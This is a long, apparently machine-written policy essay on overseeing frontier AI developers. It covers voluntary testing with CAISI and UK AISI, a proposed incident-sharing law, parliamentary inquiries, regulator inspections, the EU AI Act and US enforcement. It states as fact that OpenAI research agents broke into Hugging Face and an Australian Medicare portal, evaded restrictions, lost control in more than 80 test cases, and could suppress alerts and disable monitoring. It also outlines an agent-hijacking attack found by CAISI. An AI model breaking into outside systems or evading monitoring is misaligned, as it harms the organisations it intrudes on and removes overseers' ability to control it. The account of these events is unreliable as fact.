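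The flaws that evaluators found and developers fixed are more informative than that number, which measures activity. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's team at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. The team then combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking the agent through malicious instructions, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

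UK AISI worked on safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August. OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers unreleased prototypes, models without some of the usual guardrails, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI would strengthen a safeguard, and UK AISI would attack it again. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

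These are real improvements, although most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which chose what to publish. They also show an advantage of voluntary work, since a company that fears punishment might give inspectors only the minimum the law requires. Serious case reviews suffered in a similar way when people expected blame. Replacing weekly meetings between engineers with formal requests from lawyers would be a mistake.

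The agreements have limits as oversight. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that CAISI concentrates on national security and presents itself as the industry's main contact in government, and argues that this does not make it an independent evaluator. The published successes also involve products on their way to customers, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI had by then worked with CAISI or its predecessor for almost two years.

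Either side can withdraw. A developer can stop providing unreleased models or offer less access to them. Even if every company keeps its promises, a partnership that depends on the current administration's priorities is not very secure, because the government can change what the testers do or who leads them. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as a director of CAISI after four days, amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. It also noted that the centre had no permanent legal standing. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* reported that the White House had begun to receive informal reports from officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, by then apparently operating under a longer name.

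The term "voluntary" can also be misleading in practice. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request and under protest. Perez attributes the government's leverage to the voluntary agreements. But that same month, the Commerce Department had used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, so Anthropic temporarily withdrew them from everyone. OpenAI may well have considered whether it would face similar action if it refused.

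None of the main 2026 proposals would simply turn these agreements into law. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, this requirement would go beyond President Trump's June order, which expressly does not authorise mandatory approval. The bill would create a binding review by a different agency and leave CAISI's agreements voluntary.

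The FRONTIER Act is closer to a duty to share. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Congress had passed neither bill by the start of December. Both will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless the current one passes them first, though their sponsors could reintroduce them. Neither would affect UK AISI's agreements.

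### A statutory partnership for frontier AI

A statutory AI partnership should have a small core of public agencies. In the United States, these could be CAISI, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Each would name one senior officer with the authority to commit staff. The law should also set each member's contribution, since the English partnerships have struggled with funding.

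Frontier developers, cloud providers and companies such as Hugging Face would have a duty to report but no vote. The partnership could not work without them because they hold much of the evidence, but a developer should not help decide whether its own or a competitor's incident is serious.

The deadlines below are illustrative. They are much shorter than those in child protection because agents can copy credentials or attack another company within hours.

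| What must be shared | Who reports it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has entered an outside system without permission | The developer running the agent | 24 hours after any employee learns of it |
| A suspected AI agent has broken in, but its source is unknown | The victim or its cloud provider | 24 hours after detection |
| Agents have evaded a restriction inside a developer | The developer's named officer | Three working days |
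| A flaw in one developer's safeguards may affect others | CAISI | Immediately to the affected developer, and to others once a warning is safe |
| AI systems are doing a larger share of the work of building new models | The developer | Every three months |

The last row resembles a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the group wants to give the US government a closer view of how companies use AI to develop new models.

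These rules would probably have helped only a little once the July 2026 attack had begun. If Hugging Face had reported the intrusion, CAISI could have asked every large developer whether its agents had contacted Hugging Face's servers. That might have identified OpenAI a few days earlier, but the agents were already inside. The rule in the third row could have helped more, because in late May staff noticed agents evading restrictions. It would have worked only if those staff had told the named officer, so the law should protect employees who report directly to the partnership.

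Several existing laws would complicate this because developers' logs may contain trade secrets, customers' confidential material and personal data. A sharing law could override duties of confidence for reports to the partnership, as the English duty does for children, and restrict how recipients use the information. CAISI is working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data, which could reduce how much developers have to hand over.

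Developers risk breaching competition law if they share information directly with one another. A warning about a flaw is useful to everyone, but sharing release dates or plans for computing power could help companies coordinate at customers' expense. Reports should therefore go to the public members, who would pass on only the technical details that others need. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law, gives Congress a precedent for a narrow exemption.

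Security law may be the hardest to reconcile with a partnership. Some evidence will be classified, and many outside experts lack clearance. Export controls could also prevent American and British testers from examining the same model. The June directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models, and a similar order during an incident could stop UK AISI from examining the model involved. Two national partnerships with a standing legal exception for each other's cleared staff would be safer than one joint body to which either government could suddenly deny access.

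An AI partnership should not copy the English rule that lets partners arrange their own scrutiny, because CAISI, CISA and the FBI would all have reasons to blame someone else for a missed warning. A committee of Congress could approve the independent scrutineer instead, and question the senior officers each year about the reports they received and what they did with them.

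## Parliamentary scrutiny

Parliamentary committees can expose problems publicly but can rarely order anyone to fix them. In Britain's House of Commons, the main select committees each scrutinise a government department and its associated public bodies. They usually have about 11 members from several parties, and ministers do not sit on them.

A committee begins an inquiry by publishing its questions and inviting written evidence. Members then question witnesses, normally in public, although they can hear sensitive evidence in private. They can also ask for documents. The committee then publishes a report, and by convention the government replies within two months. A company criticised in the report has no duty to reply, which is a serious gap for AI because companies make most of the important decisions.

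### Summonses and subpoenas

Commons committees have a formal power to send for "persons, papers and records". Most witnesses accept an invitation. If someone refuses, the committee can issue a summons, and if that fails it can ask the whole House to find the person in contempt. But the House has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned a non-member since 1880. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, refused to give evidence to an inquiry into fake news. The House formally admonished him in April 2019, and he became the prime minister's chief adviser that July.

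The US Congress has stronger powers to enforce a subpoena. Ignoring one is a crime that can carry up to a year in prison, and the Senate can also ask a court to order compliance. In 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising website, for documents about how it screened adverts for sex trafficking. The chief executive refused, the Senate voted 96–0 to take him to court, and a judge ordered him to comply. In January 2017 the subcommittee reported, based partly on internal documents, that Backpage had edited adverts to hide signs of crime. A committee investigating an AI developer would want similar records of how the company's safeguards worked in practice, but more than a year might be too long to wait for them.

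Congressional power also has political limits. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the majority party usually controls subpoenas. Senators in the minority can send letters, but companies may answer them selectively. Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers* described a year-long investigation involving Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen. Many developers allegedly would not tell the investigation how many permanent jobs their sites had created.

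Most leading AI developers are based in the United States, so Congress can compel them to give evidence more easily than other legislatures can. The Commons cannot compel a witness who stays abroad. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook repeatedly declined to appear before the committee investigating fake news in 2018. When the founder of a small American software company visited London, the committee sent an official to his hotel and obtained internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed.

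As that episode suggests, commercial secrecy does not automatically defeat a committee's demand. But committees often negotiate over trade secrets, or accept a refusal because a fight would take too long. They also cannot easily examine a live technical system. A committee might obtain an escaped agent's logs by subpoena, but that would not let its staff run the agent again to see whether the new monitors catch it.

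### What becomes of committee reports

In *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees*, Benton and Russell (2013) tracked the recommendations of seven Commons select committees between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted about 40% of them and implemented a similar proportion. It was more likely to adopt small changes, but about a third of recommendations for significant policy changes also succeeded.

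That is a respectable record for bodies that mostly cannot give orders. But committees did not necessarily cause the 40% of their recommendations that were implemented. Ministers may already have been planning some of them, and a committee can improve its score by asking for less. The figures also leave out some of the influence that Benton and Russell found in interviews. For example, officials may prepare a decision more carefully if they expect to defend it at a hearing.

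Committees can have this effect only on organisations they pay attention to. *Parliament and regulators* (Gill, Bishop and Parris, 2024), a report for the Institute for Government think tank, counted select committee hearings with 116 British regulators between December 2019 and March 2024. Only 35 regulators attended a routine hearing about their work as a whole. Another 46 appeared only at other kinds of session, often about a topical problem, and 35 did not appear at all.

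Committees did not choose which regulators to question according to risk. The Financial Conduct Authority gave evidence 36 times and the Office for Nuclear Regulation twice. More hearings are not necessarily better, and a well-run nuclear regulator might need fewer. But a committee that waits for bad news will miss problems that are still developing. Gill and colleagues point to Ofgem, the energy regulator, which was slow to tighten financial requirements for new suppliers after problems emerged in 2018. Dozens of suppliers later collapsed, at an estimated cost to customers of £2.7 billion.

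### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

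OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. The prime minister revealed the breach later that month.

Both houses of Parliament had already set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, with a remit that included national security, jobs and copyright. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions closed on 14 September, before the public knew about the breach. A separate Senate inquiry was examining AI and data centres.

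The Senate inquiry asked Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to attend a hearing on 1 October. Neither went, and both companies blamed the short notice, according to CNA's *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1*. A Russian report, *Альтман и Амодей пропустят слушания в Сенате Австралии по ИИ* (2026), says the senators could not compel executives outside Australia to attend. The senators could have tried to summon the companies' local staff, but employees in Sydney may know little about an experimental agent in San Francisco.

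OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the joint committee's hearing on 6 October instead. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Altman had declined to appear before that committee too, but *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had not asked for him. With two inquiries under way, OpenAI could cooperate with one and put off the other.

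Kwon apologised and answered questions, and Anthropic's representatives gave evidence by video link. Most of the answers below come from Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

| What members wanted to know | What they learned | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI took so long to notify the government | It wanted more facts first, and staff treated the breach as a technical matter | OpenAI's internal messages |
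| Whether Services Australia would have found the breach itself | Kwon agreed that it might not have | The agency's own logs |
| Whether there were other breaches of Australian government sites | OpenAI knew of none beyond those already public; Anthropic had found none | An independent search of both companies' records |
| Whether OpenAI would notice sooner now | It said it monitored training in real time and had reported a new breach to New South Wales within 48 hours | The state government's records and unannounced tests of the monitors |

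These were useful admissions, and members did not need much technical knowledge to get them. One member asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, and Kwon conceded that it should have. But the committee could not independently check the companies' searches. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and no parliamentary staff could repeat that work.

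Parliament got more detailed evidence on 23 November, when the responsible minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. They showed that Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email and initially rated the incident's impact as "low". The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident for nine days. On 18 September the agency's security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publicise the breach without "mutual agreement".

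The government's side is much better documented than OpenAI's, probably because ministers answer to Parliament in a way that OpenAI does not. Members could not ask Kwon about the documents during his appearance because they came out seven weeks later.

### What the inquiry changed

Soon after the hearing, on 12 October, the joint committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair sent the prime minister early recommendations, including independent safety audits, expert access to company systems and deadlines for reporting incidents, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. On 10 November the government announced that it would require independent evaluation and prompt incident reports, and that a new AI safety regulator would enforce the rules.

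The committee then published its final report, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes proposals for evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers and for a standing parliamentary committee on AI. The committee also wanted to stop regulators from using certain compulsory incident reports to impose penalties, though regulators could still investigate independently. This restriction would make companies less afraid to report.

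By 24 August, the government had already promised mandatory AI standards and signalled legislation for early 2027, so the November announcement cannot simply be credited to the committee, although the government described its measures as aligned with the committee's letter. The breach would have increased the pressure on ministers even without a committee. The inquiry may have influenced the details, especially independent evaluation and reporting deadlines, but none of its recommendations has changed the law yet.

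An earlier Australian inquiry had less success. A Senate committee on AI adoption reported in November 2024, but the Australian Government (2026) did not table its response until 1 April 2026, more than 16 months later. The committee's hearings could embarrass companies but did not always get direct answers. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that the committee complained of companies' "disappointing avoidance" of its questions. According to ChannelNews' *Amazon, Meta And Google “Exploiting” Oz User’s Data To Train AI*, the committee's chair said that Amazon would not disclose specific sources of its training data. He also said that Meta had admitted to collecting Australians' public posts going back to 2007.

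### Hearing evidence in secret

A developer has legitimate reasons not to publish some evidence, such as instructions for bypassing a safeguard or test results about biological weapons. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee offers one way for legislators to see such material.

The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ under the Justice and Security Act 2013. It has nine members from both Houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they elect their own chair. The Official Secrets Act binds them, and they hear most of their evidence in private. The agencies must provide the information the committee asks for unless a minister vetoes its disclosure on grounds set out in the 2013 Act, such as national security. The committee's access to current operations is more limited.

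Each report goes to the prime minister before publication. After consulting the committee, the prime minister can have material removed if publishing it would harm the agencies' work. Asterisks mark the deletions, and the report must say whether the prime minister has excluded anything, so readers know when something is missing.

Critics argue, with good examples, that this gives the government too much control over its own scrutiny. In 2018 the committee cut short an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it question some of the intelligence officers it needed. In October 2019 it sent the prime minister a report on Russian interference. He did not clear the report until after the December election, and Parliament then took months to appoint a new committee, so the public did not see the report until July 2020. In 2025 the committee complained that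 the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees, still controlled its staff and resources.

The members have still shown some independence. In 2020 they chose Julian Lewis as chair over the candidate the prime minister was widely reported to want, and the prime minister expelled Lewis from the parliamentary party for several months.

A parliamentary committee on AI could read unredacted evaluations and the records of serious incidents. It would need strong protection against delays in publication, because the government might want to keep an incident quiet as much as the company does. The text messages about the Medicare breach are a small example of this. A law could give ministers and developers 30 days to object to specific passages and let a judge settle any disputes. The committee would then publish everything else without waiting for the judge's ruling.

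Secrecy would still weaken the members' influence. If they learned that a developer's safeguards were inadequate but could not explain why in public, they might struggle to persuade colleagues to act.

### Expertise, timing and reviewing the reviewers

Many people object that legislators do not understand AI well enough to oversee it, and that they get involved after the damage is done. The Medicare case partly supports this. Parliament held its hearing more than three months after the breach and could not test OpenAI's assurances. But OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, and the public could watch Kwon answer for the breach within two weeks of learning about it.

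Writing about regulators in general, Gill and colleagues argue that Parliament's main business is politics rather than audit, so its committees should rely on others for detailed checking. They suggest that committees concentrate on work that only Parliament can legitimately do, such as deciding what powers a regulator needs and whether it serves the public interest.

For frontier AI, this would mean questioning the evaluators rather than trying to work out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Members would ask them whether the developer had refused them anything, which of the problems they found remained unfixed, and whether anyone had pressed them to soften their conclusions. A politician with no background in biology could ask why SecureBio got less time with OpenAI's Astra model than the two organisations had agreed.

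Some parliamentary committees have already examined how AI is tested and regulated. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the British AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, access to their models for testing before release. It asked the government to name any that had refused. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee criticised Britain's financial regulators for a "wait and see" approach to AI and called for stress tests to prepare for AI-related shocks.

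Legislators can also hear from witnesses the company would not have sent. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models. Members could not verify his claim on the spot, but an independent evaluator could have followed it up.

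Overseeing review bodies is demanding, and the Institute for Government's figures suggest that committees often neglect it. Gill and colleagues recommend at least one general hearing with each regulator per parliament. A British parliament can last five years, which is far too long a gap between hearings for AI. An annual hearing would be better, with an extra one after any serious incident.

A permanent committee would make this easier, because its members would have time to learn the subject. The Australian joint committee proposed one, as did an earlier inquiry, whose *List of recommendations*, published by the Parliament of Australia, includes a statutory joint committee to provide "continuous" oversight of AI. A permanent body might also be less partisan. *Parliamentary oversight and the effects of controlled institutional settings on behavioural logics* argues that stronger institutional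 settings encourage legislators to act as overseers more than as members of their parties.

The committee would also need technical staff to read evaluations before hearings, point out which claims rest only on the developer's data, and draft follow-up questions. Gill and colleagues propose a shared support unit of parliamentary staff and people on loan from elsewhere. An AI unit should be careful about borrowing staff from developers, because those staff might soon want to return to their old jobs. The unit's budget would also need protection. The US Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after more than two decades.

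Good staff and early hearings would not force a government to follow legislators' recommendations. In 2017, Australian senators recommended that ministers pause Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts, but the government kept using the scheme's central method for more than two years afterwards.

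## Regulator feedback and enforcement

Legislators can recommend a repair, but a regulator can usually order one and punish a company that fails to make it. Most of a regulator's work comes before any punishment.

Suppose a regulator suspects that a developer's coding agents can reach the internet during tests. The regulator asks for a list of every test in the past three months and the monitor that covered each one. Inspectors then visit the developer, compare the list with the computing cluster's job records and talk to whoever answers alerts at night. They send the developer written findings and set a deadline for repairs. After the deadline, they return to check whether the new monitors work, much as Ofsted's inspectors revisit a failing council. If the monitors don't work, the regulator can fine the developer, restrict its activities or take it to court.

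### Advice and formal findings

An inspector might note that alerts go unread at night and suggest adding a second person to the rota. This is advice, and the company can disagree with it without breaking any rule. In a formal finding, the regulator states that the company broke a particular rule and can attach a penalty. The regulator has to support the finding with evidence that would survive an appeal, and the company normally has a right to reply first, so the process can take months or years.

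Advice is faster than enforcement and may get more candid answers, but engineers can rarely be sure that nobody is preparing a case against them. For example, a report that Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), commissions purely to diagnose a problem can still lead to an investigation or enforcement under its guidance.

Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure instead of penalties for private companies, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Without the threat of penalties, a company has less reason to hide a problem from officials, but also less reason to fix it.

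A reasonable compromise would be to penalise companies mainly for hiding a fault or failing to fix it. A developer that promptly reported agents evading a restriction would then get a deadline for fixing the problem, and would be fined only if it restarted the tests without doing so.

### Skilled-person reviews

Under section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, British financial regulators can also order an outside expert, known as a "skilled person", to investigate a firm. The regulator either appoints the expert itself or tells the firm to appoint someone the regulator has nominated or approved. The expert then reports to the regulator on the matter the regulator specified.

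The firm and anyone who has provided it with relevant services must give the expert all reasonable assistance. If they refuse, the regulator can ask a court for an injunction. A similar duty would be useful in AI, because a developer's cloud provider may hold records that the developer has lost or deleted.

The FCA sets the scope of every review it commissions, and the firm pays. According to FCA figures, it commissioned 31 reviews in the 2025/26 financial year, including twelve about financial crime and eight about controls and risk management. The regulated firm appointed the expert in 26 cases and the FCA in five. The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, an average of about £2.5 million each. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* lists another eight commissioned between April and June 2026, and the firms appointed the expert in all of them.

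Only three of these 31 reviews were at the largest firms, to which the FCA assigns dedicated supervision teams because their potential impact on customers and markets is greatest. Perhaps those teams can already find out most of what they need to know without a review.

For a frontier developer, £2.5 million would be a small expense. The regulator's control over the review's scope would matter much more. A regulator with a power like section 166 could have told an expert to find out which of OpenAI's evaluations had no monitor, a question outside the auditor's brief under the White House Accord. The arrangement's weakness is that firms usually appoint their own reviewer, even if the regulator has to approve the choice. In an experiment in Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more honestly once the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them.

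A critical report also has little effect if the conduct it describes is outside the regulator's powers. The FCA commissioned a skilled-person review of how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, and the reviewers found widespread inappropriate treatment. But in July 2018 the FCA said it could not discipline the bank, largely because it did not regulate commercial lending of that kind. An AI regulator whose powers covered only released products would similarly be unable to discipline a developer over an internal test.

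### When inspections change conduct

Some regulators choose whom to inspect at random, which has let economists measure what an inspection achieves.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California firms in dangerous industries, which state inspectors had chosen at random to visit, with 409 similar firms that were not inspected. It used insurance claims for workplace injuries between 1996 and 2006. Injuries fell by an average of 9.5% after an inspection, and their cost fell by 26%, according to the US Department of Labor, which reviewed the study. The study found no effect on employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

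Levine (2012) was a little generous when he told a House of Representatives committee that the analysis was like that of a clinical trial. The Department of Labor's reviewers rated the causal evidence as "moderate" because the economists could not see the full list from which the agency had drawn its names and had to build a comparison group themselves. That group may have included firms that the agency had selected but inspectors had decided not to visit.

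The same economists later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to select workplaces for inspection. It covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, mostly in manufacturing, transport and nursing homes. The selected workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the next three. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the trial, called this highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The p-value was 0.07, so if inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time.

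*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a larger estimate for the federal programme, at 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. This estimate covers a longer period and measures the effect of an actual inspection, which about a fifth of the workplaces selected by the lottery never had. Overall, the evidence suggests that safety inspections help, though perhaps by less than the Californian study implied.

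Extra inspections had much less effect in Gujarat, a state in western India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double how often it inspected a group of industrial plants, and had it assign the extra visits at random. Compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly.

The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's usual ones did. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. Duflo and colleagues modeled these choices mathematically and used the model to simulate alternatives. In the simulations, the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Nobody observed that ratio directly, so it depends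 on the model being right.

Differences in targeting and cost may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. The comparison firms in California had gone two years without an inspection, so a visit to such a firm was unusual and may have drawn attention to hazards that managers had overlooked. In Gujarat, many of the extra visits went to plants that the regulator had some reason not to inspect. Cost may also matter because a machine guard is bought once, while pollution equipment costs money every day it runs. Neither study tested these explanations against each other, but the federal data support the one about targeting. Johnson and colleagues estimate that better-chosen inspections could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

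There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could inspect them all, but it would have to choose which of their training runs and tests to examine. If a company runs 1,000 tests a month, ten of them badly monitored, and inspectors have time to examine 20, picking at random gives them about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If five of the ten are among the 50 tests with internet access, and the inspectors pick their 20 at random from those 50, the chance rises to 93%.

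Targeting inspections at tests with internet access only works if the company's list of those tests is accurate. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents got online from runs that would not have been on such a list, so inspectors who relied on it would have skipped them. Duflo and colleagues found that Gujarat's regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, even though it targeted them aggressively. Some random checks are worthwhile even if they find fewer faults, because they can show that the list is wrong.

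### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act lets a regulator carry out most of the cycle described above. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and attack.

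The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

| Article | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the test for systemic risk |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and other information | It needs them to assess compliance, or the panel makes a substantiated request |
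| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate the model itself | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | The Commission can require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | The Commission can fine the developer | The developer has broken the rules, withheld information or access, or ignored a required measure |

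The scientists on the panel can prompt an evaluation, but they cannot give orders. Under Article 92 on ai-act-law.eu, an alert is one ground for an evaluation, and the AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it begins. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

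Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* reproduces the wording of the strongest power, which lets the Commission "request" measures from a developer. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine under Article 101. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand. If the developer offers commitments during that dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

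The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a data protection company, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance might hurt a company more than a fine.

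The Act may not fully cover internal deployment. Its preamble says the duties on models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. That exception might cover the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. That interpretation is most plausible for a model that eventually goes on sale. Ordering a developer to withdraw a model from the market would also have no effect if the model was never sold.

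### The first information requests

The Commission used these powers within a month, sending two sets of requests under Article 91 in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The first set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

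News reports often combine the two, so readers may think the Commission questioned more than 30 developers about rogue agents. The Commission did not publish how many companies received the safety questions or which ones. Virkkunen confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic among them.

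A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach. In October it was still reviewing the replies, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. The requests show that the Commission was willing to start the cycle, but evaluation and repair are harder.

The AI Office also wants information that developers do not choose to provide. It has opened an anonymous channel for staff and contractors, with a secure inbox through which officials can ask follow-up questions. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also complain about that developer. The Office's general complaints form does not cover the duties on general-purpose models or accept anonymous complaints.

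### Enforcement after the event

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI models, so authorities have turned to general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, one of which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

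The FTC can demand documents and sue, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It can seek a penalty if the company later violates an FTC order. Facebook agreed to an order over its privacy practices in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated that order. An order about agent monitoring could work similarly, though it would probably come long after the incident that prompted it.

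California acted faster. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

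According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law through misleading statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and make each defendant pay $2,500 per violation.

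That penalty could be very small. The complaint refers to more than 80 cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing. If the court counted each case as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would total about $400,000. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as one for each person a company misled, which could make the penalty far larger. Still, the court-ordered changes are likely to matter more than the penalty.

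OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in the complaint that OpenAI had since found internally deployed agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. No court had ruled on any of his claims when he filed the complaint.

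One clear benefit of the lawsuit is that it put the figure of 80 cases into a public document. But Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta using the same figure to argue that the attack was part of a pattern. Another developer might respond by looking less hard for such cases, or by telling officials about fewer of them. The Australian committee's proposal to keep certain incident reports out of penalty cases would reduce that risk.

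Relying on courts instead of inspectors also slows enforcement. Perez points out that American state AI laws create duties to report, assess or disclose, but no powers to interrupt a system. Even if California wins, the court will be ruling on what OpenAI should have done about models that OpenAI may no longer use.

### Capture

In Gujarat, officials who had discretion over which plants to inspect mostly visited the ones they thought were dirtiest. Critics of regulation often predict "capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. A captured regulator could easily use such discretion to spare the companies it favors. The Gujarat inspections are evidence against this simplest version of the worry, although a regulator can inspect a company often and still punish it lightly.

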